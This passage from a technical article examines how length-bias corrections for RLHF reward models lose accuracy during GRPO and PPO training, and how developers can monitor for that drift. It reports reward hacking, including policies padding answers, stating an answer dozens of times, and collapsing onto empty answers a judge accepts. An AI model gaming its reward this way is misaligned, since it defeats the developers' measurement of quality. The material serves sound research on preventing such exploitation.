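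The direct evidence from training is about average levels. In the GRPO run described earlier, where Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a fixed length penalty, the strongest penalty reduced average response length from 204 to 170 tokens and raised average expressed confidence from 0.80 to 0.84. Sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. The run shows that pressure on length can change an unmeasured feature. It doesn't show that the length coefficient changed, because a uniform rise in confidence adds the same amount to every score without changing the slope. The slope changes only if the relationship between confidence and length changes.

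### When longer answers stop being better

The regression also leaves out quality, the only omitted feature whose effect on the score the correction should preserve. The relationship between quality and length differs even between fixed datasets. In Zhao and colleagues' dialogue test data, people preferred the longer response in 58% of pairs. On RewardBench, as noted above, the shorter response is right 60% of the time. A correction fitted to one dataset would therefore remove a different amount of real quality from the score than a correction fitted to the other.

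Training can change the link within a single run. Suppose the score rises by 0.005 per token on the calibration sample, of which 0.004 is bias and 0.001 is quality. A regression subtracts the whole 0.005, so the policy gets no credit for useful detail from the start. Then suppose the policy begins to pad its longer answers, and the extra tokens stop adding anything. What happens next depends on the reward model:

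- If the reward model recognises padding, the score now rises by only 0.004 per token. The frozen correction takes away 0.001 more than that and pushes the policy towards shorter answers.
- If it doesn't recognise padding, the score still rises by 0.005 per token, but now all of it is bias. The frozen coefficient, which was too large at the start, has become correct.

In the second case nothing in the scores has changed, so a developer who refitted the regression would get 0.005 again and see no sign that the policy had started padding.

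Experiments on math problems suggest that the value of an extra token can vary a lot. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and a bonus for short correct answers. At the start, it solved 88.8% of a standard set of problems, using 5,553 tokens on average. In one run, accuracy fell by only one percentage point as the average length fell to 2,778 tokens, then by another 20 points as it fell to 970. Most of the tokens removed at first were apparently unnecessary, while many of those removed later had helped the model reach correct answers. These figures compare the policy at different stages of training, and other things changed along the way, so they don't give the slope of quality against length at any one stage. But they make it hard to believe that a single number could describe the value of length throughout a run.

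### Unfamiliar text

The bias function b(c), which has stayed fixed so far, can also change during training. It is an average over the responses in the calibration sample, but the reward model scores the whole text, not just its length. An extra hundred tokens of ordinary prose may receive a different bonus from an extra hundred tokens of text that was rare in the reward model's training data, such as the same list restated three times. If reinforcement learning introduces that kind of text, the average bonus at a given length can change. A flexible curve doesn't prevent this, because LOWESS could fit the old responses perfectly at every length and still be wrong about the new ones.

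It is hard to predict how the bonus will change, because a reward model's errors on unfamiliar text have no fixed relationship to length. The right coefficient may rise or fall, or length may come to explain very little of the error.

The evidence on this comes from studies of how well whole reward models train a policy. Lamparth and colleagues cite findings from RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench, that reward models with high benchmark scores could still give poor results in PPO when the reward model and the policy came from different model families. They also cite an earlier comparison in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score trained the weakest policy. Both results fit the idea that a reward model's behaviour on a fixed test set is a poor guide to its behaviour on a particular policy's writing. Neither result isolates the length bonus, so they make it plausible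 that the bias function changes with the policy, but they don't measure that change.

### Division by the group's reward spread

GRPO adds a complication that comes from the training algorithm. It converts each corrected score into an advantage, which determines how strongly the update reinforces a response:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

A correction of k per token contributes −k × (length − average length) / standard deviation to this figure. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out that a length term added to the reward keeps its full weight in the numerator even when the rest of the reward barely differs between responses. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales that term by an amount that varies between prompts and during training.

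Within a group, the division scales everything equally, so it doesn't change the trade-off between length and quality, and a perfect correction would stay perfect. But the division can magnify errors in the correction. Suppose a frozen correction over-penalises length by 0.001 per token, and the policy writes four responses to a prompt. In one case, the shortest and longest responses are good (quality 1) and the other two are bad (quality 0). In the other case, all four are equally good.

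| Length in tokens | Advantage when quality differs | Advantage when quality is equal |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| 300 | −0.94 | 0.45 |
| 350 | −1.04 | −0.45 |
| 400 | 0.84 | −1.34 |

When the answers differ in quality, the advantages without any error would be 1 for the good answers and −1 for the bad ones, and the error shifts them by at most 0.16. When the answers are equal in quality, the advantages should all be zero, so any nonzero advantages come entirely from the error. These are as large as the advantages that separate good answers from bad ones, and they would be the same if the error were a tenth as large.

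Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, proves this cancellation for a different kind of added reward. Wang trained language models to complete multi-step tasks in a text-based household, with a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed at the task, the bonus could account for nearly all the variation in reward, and dividing by the standard deviation cancelled its coefficient. The advantages were about equally large with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and in all three runs the policy ended up predicting well but almost never completing the task. Removing only the division restored the success rate to that of training without the bonus. The paper is a single-author preprint and its bonus had nothing to do with length, but the algebra applies to any small term that accounts for most of the variation in reward within a group.

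How often a length error would dominate depends on the reward. When a checker marks answers right or wrong, all the answers in a group often get the same mark, so only length makes their scores differ. A learned reward model rarely gives two responses the same score, and its ordinary noise usually adds to the spread of scores, which limits how much the length error is magnified. The length error then dominates only where it varies more than the rest of the score.

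The weight of a length term can change even in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. *TRiMS* (2026) gives the standard deviation for a group of G responses with k correct as √(k(G − k)) / G. For 16 responses, this is 0.5 when half are correct and 0.24 when 15 are. Ignoring the spread that length itself adds, a fixed length coefficient therefore counts about twice as much when nearly all of the policy's answers to a prompt are correct as when half are. *TRiMS* proposes dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's, which gives every group the same scale.

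Lee and colleagues blame this division for collapses in their training runs. They added a length term for wrong answers, with weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, and all three runs lost more than 20 points of accuracy. But one of the two runs without the term also collapsed, so it's unclear how much the term contributed. The printed reward also doesn't match their explanation. It penalizes wrong answers more the shorter they are, whereas in their derivation the penalty grows with length. They also say the advantage can grow without limit when responses have nearly equal lengths, but by their formula it is always 1 in absolute value in a group of two. Only the effect of a one-token difference grows. Their general point about groups in which every answer is wrong still holds, but the experiments provide little evidence for it.

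Some problems with length terms in GRPO come from subtracting the group mean. Li and colleagues give the example of six answers to a problem, three of them correct. A length penalty leaves the correct answers with rewards of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and the wrong ones with 0. The longest correct answer still scores above every wrong answer, but it is now below the group's average of 0.255. Its advantage falls from 1 to −0.17, so training would discourage a correct answer. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation would leave the advantage negative, because its sign depends only on whether the reward is above or below the mean. A correction's coefficient can therefore be small enough to keep every correct answer ahead of every wrong one and still turn some correct answers into negative examples.

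Results on the division are mixed. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), the closest to the setting of a learned reward model, argues that dividing by the spread gives extra weight to prompts where scores are tightly clustered and differ mostly by noise. Removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of responses with a Bradley-Terry style reward, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and noise-free. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also found little effect on school mathematics problems. A variant without the division or GRPO's usual adjustment for response length reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy in two runs, compared with 52.6% for the standard method. Those runs used a 1-billion-parameter model and lasted only 80 steps, which leaves little time for a small bias to build up.

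Dividing by the standard deviation can also change where training ends up. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculated where a policy settles when it earns a bonus for varied answers. The division moved that point by up to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and trained 9-billion-parameter models settled within 0.01 of the predicted point. The shift would be a different size for a length term, and would depend on how the rewards in each group are distributed.

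PPO has a similar problem. Many implementations divide each batch of rewards by its standard deviation to keep training stable, and Lamparth and colleagues show that this has the same effect as multiplying β by that standard deviation. In the example with bias B, a nominal β of 0.4 gives an error of 25 extra tokens. If the corrected scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the effective β is 0.2, and the optimum no longer exists. Subtracting a length bonus usually narrows the spread of the scores, so a correction can lower the effective β and lead the policy to exploit any remaining bias more.

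## How quickly does a frozen correction lose accuracy?

No general rate is known. Nobody appears to have reported how the error in a length correction's coefficient grows over a PPO or GRPO run with a preference-trained reward model. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made the closest measurement in *Unlocking the Critic*. They fitted a length correction once, on 512 responses, and then trained against the corrected score for more than 300 steps. The share of responses that their reward marked as correct exceeded the true share by at most one percentage point at the start and by about five points by step 300.

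### A correction fitted once

The score in this study comes from a critic instead of a preference reward model. In PPO, a critic is a second network that predicts a response's eventual reward from the text so far. Here the reward was 1 for a correct answer to a math problem and 0 otherwise, so the critic's output at the last token approximates the probability that the answer is correct. Developers normally discard the critic when training ends. Li and colleagues trained one on about 563,000 responses that a verifier (an automatic answer checker) had graded, froze it, and used its output as the reward for further training of a 4-billion-parameter model.

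This critic gives long responses lower scores, the reverse of the usual length bias. Part of the difference is deserved, because long responses to these problems are more often wrong. Accuracy was 92% in the shortest tenth of responses and 14% among those that ran into the length limit. But the score also fell with length when correctness stayed the same: from 0.92 to 0.61 among correct responses and from 0.37 to 0.17 among incorrect ones. Because Li and colleagues had a verifier, they could separate the deserved part from the bias:

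1. Sample 512 responses from the policy and mark each with the verifier. In this sample, 53.5% were correct.
2. Sort the responses by length into ten groups, called deciles.
3. In each decile, take the average score of the correct responses and subtract the average score of all correct responses in the sample. Do the same for the incorrect ones.
4. Average the two differences. The result is that decile's offset, which plays the role of b(c).
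5. Subtract the offset from the score of every response in the decile.
6. Set a threshold so that 53.5% of the corrected scores lie above it. It came out at 0.5215.

A response earns a reward of 1 if its corrected score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. On the calibration sample, this reward matched the verifier 93.4% of the time.

A made-up example shows why step 3 treats correct and incorrect responses separately. Suppose correct responses average 0.80 overall and 0.66 in a long decile, a difference of −0.14, while incorrect ones average 0.25 overall and 0.19 in that decile, a difference of −0.06. The offset is the mean of the two differences, −0.10, so the correction adds 0.10 to every score in the decile. A wrong answer that scored 0.30 rises to 0.40 and still fails. Now suppose only 14% of the long responses are correct and the offset is calculated without separating the two groups.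 The decile's average is 0.29 below the overall average, so the correction adds 0.29 and the same wrong answer passes with 0.59.

The fit was imperfect from the start. With 512 responses, each decile holds about 51. If 92% of the responses in the shortest decile were correct, as in a larger sample of 16,384, about four incorrect responses determined half of that decile's offset. A single offset also can't remove the bias from both correct and incorrect responses when it is stronger in one group than in the other. After the correction, score and length still had a correlation of −0.26 among correct responses and +0.22 among incorrect ones.

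### The threshold drifted while the ranking held

Li and colleagues ran the frozen reward three times without further labels, for 310 to 378 steps. The reward's pass rate began 0.5 to 1.0 points above the verifier's solve rate and was 4.5 to 5.4 points above it by step 300. The gap averaged 2.7 to 3.0 points over those steps, about halfway between its values at the start and at step 300, which is what steady growth would produce. It grew by roughly 1.4 points per 100 steps.

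*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends separating the gap between reward and truth before training from the growth in that gap during training. This comparison only works if the reward and the truth share a scale, as a pass rate and a solve rate do. A preference reward model's score shares no natural unit with human judgement, which may be one reason nobody has published a similar figure for an ordinary length correction.

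The excess is also a net figure, equal to the share of answers that were wrong but passed minus the share that were correct but failed. The reward may therefore have made more errors of both kinds than the excess shows. On the training problems, the true solve rate rose from about 52% to between 53% and 54%, so only one or two points of the five- or six-point rise in the pass rate came from solving more problems. Training with the verifier itself raised the solve rate from 52.2% to 55.8%.

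On held-out tests the difference was much smaller. At step 300, one of the frozen-reward runs averaged 41.1% over four test sets, compared with 41.8% for the verifier-trained model and 40.0% for the policy both started from. The frozen reward measurably lost accuracy, but this did little visible harm to test scores over 300 steps.

The critic's ability to rank responses showed no significant trend in the two label-free runs tested. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct response scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, changed by +0.001 and −0.006 per 100 steps. The threshold that best separated correct from incorrect responses was less stable, moving between 0.33 and 0.64 across the runs that trained normally.

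A ranking can stay perfect while a fixed threshold becomes wrong, as in this invented example:

| Response | Correct? | Score at the start | Score later |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | No | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Q | No | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| R | Yes | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| S | Yes | 0.85 | 0.97 |

At the start, a threshold of 0.52 passes only the correct answers. Later, every score is 0.12 higher. Both correct answers still rank above both wrong ones, so AUC is still 1, but Q, a wrong answer, now passes. Any threshold between 0.57 and 0.72 would fix this. In a real run the scores wouldn't all rise equally, but a policy that moves towards responses the critic rates highly will produce more wrong answers that score above the original threshold.

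If GRPO were used without a threshold, a uniform rise like this would be harmless, but a wrong length coefficient would still do harm. The threshold's drift therefore does not measure how fast a length coefficient drifts.

The stable ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. AUC was calculated on the pooled responses to all problems, and in a sample from the starting policy, differences between problems accounted for about 90% of the variation in score. A critic can therefore do well on this measure by telling hard problems from easy ones, even if it has become worse at comparing two attempts at the same problem, where a length error would matter. The estimates are also imprecise. The steeper of the two slopes is compatible with a true decline of about 0.02 per 100 steps, twice the one significant decline the study found elsewhere.

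The movement of the best threshold, however, may have mattered less than it seems. The critic pushes most scores towards 0 or 1, so few responses lie in the middle, and moving the threshold there changes few verdicts. Li and colleagues also calculated the best threshold from scores without the length correction. They did not report what the decile offsets would have been on later responses, so the study measures the drift of the whole corrected reward, not of the length correction alone.

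Mixing in true labels slowed the loss of accuracy. In another run, the verifier supplied the reward for a random half of the responses and the frozen critic for the rest. By the end, the excess was 1.3 points overall and 2.6 points on the half that the critic scored. If the labels had only replaced half of the faulty rewards, the excess on the critic-scored half would still have been about five points. The true labels probably also kept the policy away from some of the responses that the critic overrates. This is one run, and the remedy requires a verifier, which developers lack when they rely on a preference reward model.

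### Training on the continuous score

Li and colleagues also removed the threshold and used the corrected score directly as the reward, which is closer to how developers use a length correction in RLHF. They refitted the length curve on about 12,000 finished responses and varied how much of it they applied. One run used no correction, one used the whole curve, and two followed the curve up to either 2,828 or 3,558 tokens and held the correction constant for longer responses.

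Each setting has a debiasing strength, which is the spread of the length offsets among eight responses to the same problem, divided by the average score gap between correct and incorrect responses. That gap was 0.256, so at a strength of 56% the offsets typically varied by about 0.14 among the eight responses. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems on which the starting policy scored 21.2%.

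| Debiasing strength | Steps | Change in response length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

Without a correction, the critic favoured short responses and the policy's responses became shorter. With the full correction curve, they became longer. The curve had been fitted to remove the bias on a fixed sample, but it was apparently too strong once the policy could train against it. Interpolating between the middle two runs suggests that applying the correction at about 20% strength would have kept response length steady. This estimate is rough because each setting had only one run and the runs lasted different numbers of steps.

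In an older run by the same researchers, also on an uncorrected critic score, responses shortened much faster, by 73% within 100 steps, and held-out accuracy fell by 17 points. The average score, which should have matched the share of correct answers, was 0.19 too high at the start and eventually 0.70 too high. That run used an earlier critic and policy and a longer response limit.

Accuracy rose and then fell in all four runs in the table, and the run with the largest gain also had the largest drop. It peaked at 29.2%, above the 25.0% reached by training with the verifier, but ended below the starting policy. By then, 97% of its training responses hit the length limit, and the average response stated its answer 68 times, up from about two.

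Most of the change in response length probably came from errors present at step 0, because the policy started responding to whatever length preference the corrected score still had. But the 56% run also shows how an initial error can make a reward less accurate later. Between steps 80 and 250, the share of responses that finished within the limit fell from 36% to 2%, and AUC fell from 0.968 to 0.932, the significant decline mentioned above. The policy had moved to responses unlike those the critic was trained on. The speed at which a correction loses accuracy therefore depends partly on its initial error.

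### What a pass mark prevents, and what it costs

A continuous reward rises with every increase in score, even one that comes only from a change in length, whereas a pass mark gives no further reward once a response has passed. If a correct response already passes with a corrected score of 0.60, raising the score to 0.90 by changing the response's length adds no reward. Only responses near the pass mark can gain from the remaining length bias.

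With a pass/fail threshold of 0.6 and no length correction, responses shortened by 20% in 100 steps and accuracy fell by four points. With the continuous score and no correction, they had shortened by 35% in 87 steps, so the threshold slowed the exploitation without stopping it. With both the correction and the threshold, average length stayed within 13% of its starting value. Li and colleagues conclude that the threshold determines whether the policy drifts at all. The evidence for that is incomplete, because the correction they paired with the threshold had a debiasing strength of 91%, and no run with the continuous score used a correction that strong.

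A pass-or-fail reward discards differences in quality among passing responses, so the policy gets no credit for turning a barely acceptable answer into a clearly good one. The three pass-or-fail runs peaked at 25.7% on average, compared with 29.2% for the best continuous run. After an adjustment for picking the best of many noisy evaluations, the continuous run still led, with 25.7% against 21.4% to 22.7% for the pass-or-fail runs. A threshold also magnifies small differences in score, since a corrected score of 0.53 earns the full reward and 0.51 earns none.

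Applying the same idea to a preference reward model would be awkward. Li and colleagues could set the pass mark by matching a known solve rate, but essays and advice have no solve rate, so a developer would have to choose the mark some other way. In GRPO, a group of responses that all pass or all fail also provides no learning signal.

### Why the figure may not carry over

The main result comes from three runs of one 4-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, all under the same condition and with the same recorded seed settings. Several features of the setup probably slowed the drift. The critic had already trained on responses from policies up to 100 steps further along than the policy it was then used to train. Each batch of 1,024 responses produced a single small update. Average response length barely changed and the limit stayed at 5,120 tokens, so few responses fell outside the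 range of lengths on which Li and colleagues had fitted the length offsets. A KL penalty might have slowed the drift further, but the runs didn't use one.

When Li and colleagues lowered the length limit from 5,120 to 4,096 tokens and repeated the fit with the same critic and starting policy, the original offsets no longer balanced short and long responses. They had to multiply the offsets by 1.7, and the threshold rose from 0.52 to 0.65. With this new correction, the average excess over 300 steps was 1.4 points, about half of what it had been at the higher limit. Since a modest change in the length limit made this much difference, the rate of 1.4 points per 100 steps is a poor guide to other models and tasks.

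### Training steps as a clock

How long a correction lasts is easiest to express in training steps, but a step count from one run is a poor guide to another because a step can be one small update or several large ones. The training algorithm also changed the timing, even with the same critic, correction and starting policy. When Li and colleagues repeated the 56% run with GRPO-style advantages, more than 90% of responses hit the length limit from step 150, compared with step 231 under PPO's usual method.

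Verifiers also fail at widely different times. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one study it cites, a language model judged answers to mathematics problems, and five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly onto empty answers that the judge accepted. In another, the reward from a logic checker diverged from the true reward at about step 250. These are failures of whole verifiers, so we can't use them to estimate how quickly a length correction loses accuracy, but they make it very unlikely that all corrections last the same number of steps.

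A frozen correction may lose accuracy suddenly. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared a small trained verifier's judgements with GPT-4o's on 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. The two agreed closely for about 450 steps, then diverged sharply, and training eventually collapsed. Extrapolating from a check at step 300 would have missed the divergence.

A possible explanation is that the policy has to discover some weaknesses before it can exploit them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that the damage from a faulty verifier depends mainly on how often the policy already shows the behaviour that triggers the fault, and on how strongly that behaviour correlates with correct answers. A policy may need hundreds of steps to find a phrase that fools a judge. Response length varies in every batch, so a policy can exploit an error in how length is scored immediately. That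 would fit the quick changes in length in the continuous runs, although nobody has compared the two kinds of fault directly.

Accuracy at the start is a poor predictor of how well training will go. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, the verifier accepted wrong numerical answers within an interval around the right one. The researchers then kept only the half of the interval on one side of the right answer. The one-sided verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but training against it went worse, probably because all of its errors pushed the policy in the same direction. A wrong length coefficient also pushes the policy in one direction.

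Existing theory says little about how quickly a frozen correction loses accuracy. The equations in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) for training under a noisy verifier could in principle handle changing error rates, but the paper's experiments keep the rates fixed. Gupta and Joshi note that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of responses. They cite one verifier whose rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger, which suggests that a fixed test can miss large changes in accuracy.

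### KL divergence as a clock

The classic study that tracks reward against KL divergence instead of training steps is Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward model, labelled comparisons with it, and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

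best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted for each proxy, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. Both curves rise and then fall. For reinforcement learning, the slope is zero at the peak, where d = e^(α/β − 1). The peak's location is very sensitive to the constants. With α = 1, the peak is at a KL divergence of 20 nats (the natural-log unit of KL) when β is 0.40, and at 41 nats when β is 0.35. These values are illustrative, but they show that with a slightly more robust reward model, the policy could reach about twice the KL divergence before the curve starts to fall.

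For a fixed training method, KL was a good measure of how far training had progressed. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, since it changed how far the policy moved without improving the gold score at a given KL. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a run twice as long reached about four times the KL.

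KL divergence from the initial policy is an unreliable measure of how out of date a correction is when the optimisation methods differ. Reinforcement learning moved much further in KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare them. A policy can increase its KL through changes that don't affect the reward, and a change that adds little KL can alter its behaviour considerably.

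The safe distance also depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to √min(log M, KL), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Increasing KL beyond about log M brings no more improvement and risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons therefore extends the safe distance by only about 2.3 nats. No similar formula exists relating the safe distance to the size of a calibration sample.

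For a length correction, KL can at least limit how far the mean response length could have shifted. A step in the proof by Aouad and colleagues shows that the mean of a normally distributed quantity with standard deviation σ can't shift by more than σ√(2 × KL). If response length is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 tokens, its mean can shift by at most 100 tokens at a KL divergence of 0.5 nats and 400 tokens at 8 nats. In the earlier example of a curved bias, a shift of 100 tokens was enough to halve the correct coefficient. But the actual shift could be zero if the policy changed only in tone or content, so a large KL is a reason to check the correction but a poor measure of its error.

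Experiments with DPO also suggest that KL and length don't change together. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve above also describes DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Smaller models and those with smaller KL budgets relied more on length. A length correction in the training objective changed the win rate at a given KL but did not prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

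### Length as a clock

For a correction based on length, the change in response lengths is the most relevant of the three clocks. It shows directly whether the policy is writing responses of lengths that were rare in the calibration sample, and it takes no extra work to record. It would have flagged the 56% run, where the average response grew by a third.

A check on average length would have missed the drift in the main runs, where length stayed within 13% of its starting value while the reward's excess grew by about four points. The policy's responses changed in some other way that the critic rewarded. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to infer which features, such as style, tone and informativeness, a model's responses favoured. They found that over repeated rounds of preference training, the mix of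 features moved progressively further from that of the initial model. They didn't measure how this affected a length correction, whose right coefficient can depend on such features.

The right length can also change during training. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* argues that any fixed length threshold goes out of date for this reason. After 800 steps with a fixed threshold of about 4,000 tokens, a model scored 32.5% on a set of competition problems, compared with 41.0% for ordinary GRPO. But a single score at step 800 can't show whether the threshold became too strict during training or was too strict from the start.

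## How can one tell during a run that the correction no longer fits?

Step counts and KL divergence are poor indicators of when a correction has failed, so a developer has to test the correction on the policy's current responses. A fixed set of responses is not enough, because Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on it can be identical whether a correction succeeds or fails in training. Of the four available checks, two use numbers the run already produces, one needs a language model to rewrite responses, and one needs people.

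Published guidance on monitoring is only general. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* recommends tracking the distribution of scores, disagreement among verifiers, and responses that score unusually high but do poorly on independent checks. Lamparth and colleagues logged response length, reward, KL, loss and gradient norm at every step of the GRPO runs with a fixed length penalty. The length curves showed that the penalty was working, but the rise in expressed confidence and the fall in factual accuracy appeared only when they evaluated the policies after 600 steps.

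### Responses outside the calibrated range

The easiest check is to count the current responses that are shorter or longer than nearly everything in the calibration sample. If the limits are the sample's 1st and 99th percentiles, about 2% of responses fall outside them at the start. In the earlier example of a curved bias, lengths had a mean of 300 tokens and a standard deviation of 100, so the limits are 67 and 533 tokens. If the mean moves to 400, about 9% of responses fall outside. In a batch of 512, that is roughly 48 responses instead of 10, an increase that is easy to see.

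The check has to respond when even a small share of responses fall outside the limits. At a mean length of 400 tokens, the right coefficient for bias A had already halved, although nine in ten responses were still within the limits. The check can also raise a false alarm when a bias is exactly linear in length, because the correction then stays accurate at any length.

The same count works for paragraph breaks, headers or bold text, but checking each feature separately misses unusual combinations. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a joint measure, the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how features vary together. The paper computes each response's distance from the starting policy's responses inside a specially trained reward model, and reports the share so far away that fewer than 1% of the starting responses should be. It found that this share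 tracked reward hacking across several models and datasets. A developer without that reward model could apply the formula to counted features. For two features, measured in SDs from their averages (z₁ and z₂) and with correlation ρ,

distance² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose length and headers have a correlation of 0.8 in the calibration sample. A response 1.5 SDs above average on both has a squared distance of 2.5, which is ordinary. A response 1.5 SDs shorter than average with 1.5 SDs more headers has a squared distance of 22.5, far beyond the 1% cut-off of 9.2. Each of its features is within the normal range, but the combination is almost absent from the sample. (Header counts aren't normally distributed, so it is safer to take the cut-off from the sample itself.)

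A high share of outliers shows that the policy has moved away from the data the correction was based on. The correction may still fit, since a policy also moves when it learns to write better answers. The correction can also fail when the share is low, because the policy may have changed in ways nobody measured, such as tone.

### The slope within prompts

The next check measures how the corrected score still varies with response length. For each prompt, it subtracts the group's average length and average corrected score from those of each response, then fits a single line to the results from all prompts together. This adds almost no computation in GRPO, which already samples and scores several responses to each prompt.

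Subtracting the averages matters because training compares responses to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues fitted the LOWESS correction for five reward models and tested it on 512 held-out AlpacaEval prompts, with 64 responses to each. The average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses, but rose slightly within prompts, from 0.103 to 0.116. A developer who looked only at the pooled figure would have concluded that the correction worked. For one reward model, the within-prompt correlation went from +0.088 to −0.228, so a mild preference for long answers became a stronger preference for short ones.

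The slope is more useful here than the correlation because it is in the same units as the coefficient. If the coefficient is frozen at 0.004 per token and the correct value falls to 0.002, the slope of the corrected score falls by 0.002.

### How small a change is visible

Whether a developer can see a change of that size depends on the slope's standard error, which is approximately

standard error = residual reward SD / (length SD × √n)

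The residual reward SD is the spread of scores around the fitted line, and n is the number of responses. The table assumes a residual reward SD of 1.

| Responses | Length SD in tokens | Standard error | A change of 0.002, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100 | 0.00044 | 4.5 |
| 512 | 20 | 0.0022 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 100 | 0.0035 | 0.6 |

A fall from 0.004 to 0.002 is clearly visible with 512 responses of varied length, but not if the responses to each prompt are all about the same length. A single group of eight is too small to show it even when lengths vary widely. The relevant length SD is the one within prompts, which can be much smaller than the SD over the whole batch. Removing the prompt averages also uses up some of the data, but with 64 groups of eight varied-length responses, this raises the standard error only from 0.00044 to 0.00047.

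Combining batches reduces the standard error, but slowly. With a length SD of 20, it takes about 5,600 responses, or eleven batches of 512, to bring it down to a third of the change, and the policy may have drifted by then. However, an error in the coefficient also does less immediate harm when lengths vary little, because an update that slightly favours higher-scoring responses shifts the average length in proportion to the slope times the variance of length. The same error therefore shifts the average length 25 times less at an SD of 20 than at 100.

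Frequent checking produces false alarms. With a threshold of two standard errors, a correction that fits perfectly would still trigger about 14 alarms in 300 steps if checked at every step. Lamparth and colleagues recommend judging changes against a multiple of the standard error and stating the confidence level, noting that a band of one standard error gives only about 68% confidence. For a check at every step, a more sensible trigger is a change of three standard errors or one that persists over several batches.

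### What a slope does and doesn't prove

A non-zero slope of corrected score against length may reflect quality, because the corrected score still includes credit for good answers. If each extra token adds 0.001 of real quality, a perfect correction leaves a slope of 0.001, and pushing it to zero would penalise useful detail. A developer should therefore compare the slope with its value at the start of training, provided the correction was sound then, and investigate if it changes.

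A zero slope does not prove that the correction works either. After the frozen correction for bias B, the leftover bonus was 0.00001 × (L − 300)², where L is the response length in tokens. If lengths are spread evenly around 300 tokens, the best-fitting line is flat, but a 600-token response still receives 0.9 undeserved points. Fitting separate lines to the shorter and longer halves would reveal the curve, with slopes of about −0.002 and +0.002. With 256 responses in each half, the standard errors are about 0.001, so this test needs more than one batch to be convincing. Errors can also cancel between kinds of prompt, or between correct and incorrect answers.

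In best-of-64 experiments, Lamparth and colleagues tested a method by Fein and colleagues that removes a length-related direction from the reward model's internal activations. For one reward model, this brought the within-prompt correlation from −0.061 to −0.011, but the selected responses won only 46.2% of length-controlled comparisons against those chosen with the uncorrected score. With LOWESS correction, the reward model left with the strongest correlation, −0.228, selected responses that won 51.2%. Both differences from 50% were statistically significant. Five reward models and one policy are too few to establish how well the slope predicts outcomes in general, but these results rule out using the slope alone as a pass mark.

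### Rewriting the same answer

A developer can separate length from quality by having a language model lengthen or shorten a response from the current policy without changing its content, then scoring both versions. If the correction still fits, the two corrected scores should be about equal.

Comparing a response's score with that of its rewrite gives misleading results because language models also tidy up what they rewrite. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, describe a short answer about the history of shooter games that opened without capital letters and scored 0.117. A longer rewrite scored 0.155, which looks like a large length bonus. But when the model shortened that rewrite, the score fell only to 0.147, so most of the gain had come from cleaner writing. Their method therefore compares the rewrite with the rewrite of the rewrite, so both versions have had the same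 tidying.

Their tests suggest that the double-rewrite estimate is well suited to monitoring. They used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, because length should have almost no effect on its score. They selected film reviews so that the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%. The simple difference in average score between long and short reviews grew with this correlation, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. During a run, a regression slope can change merely because the policy has begun to put its best material in longer answers, whereas the double-rewrite estimate should change only if the reward model treats length differently in the new text.

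The simple comparison gave much larger length effects than double rewriting on several leading reward models. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of simple comparisons. If they are right, some regression-based corrections subtract too much from the start.

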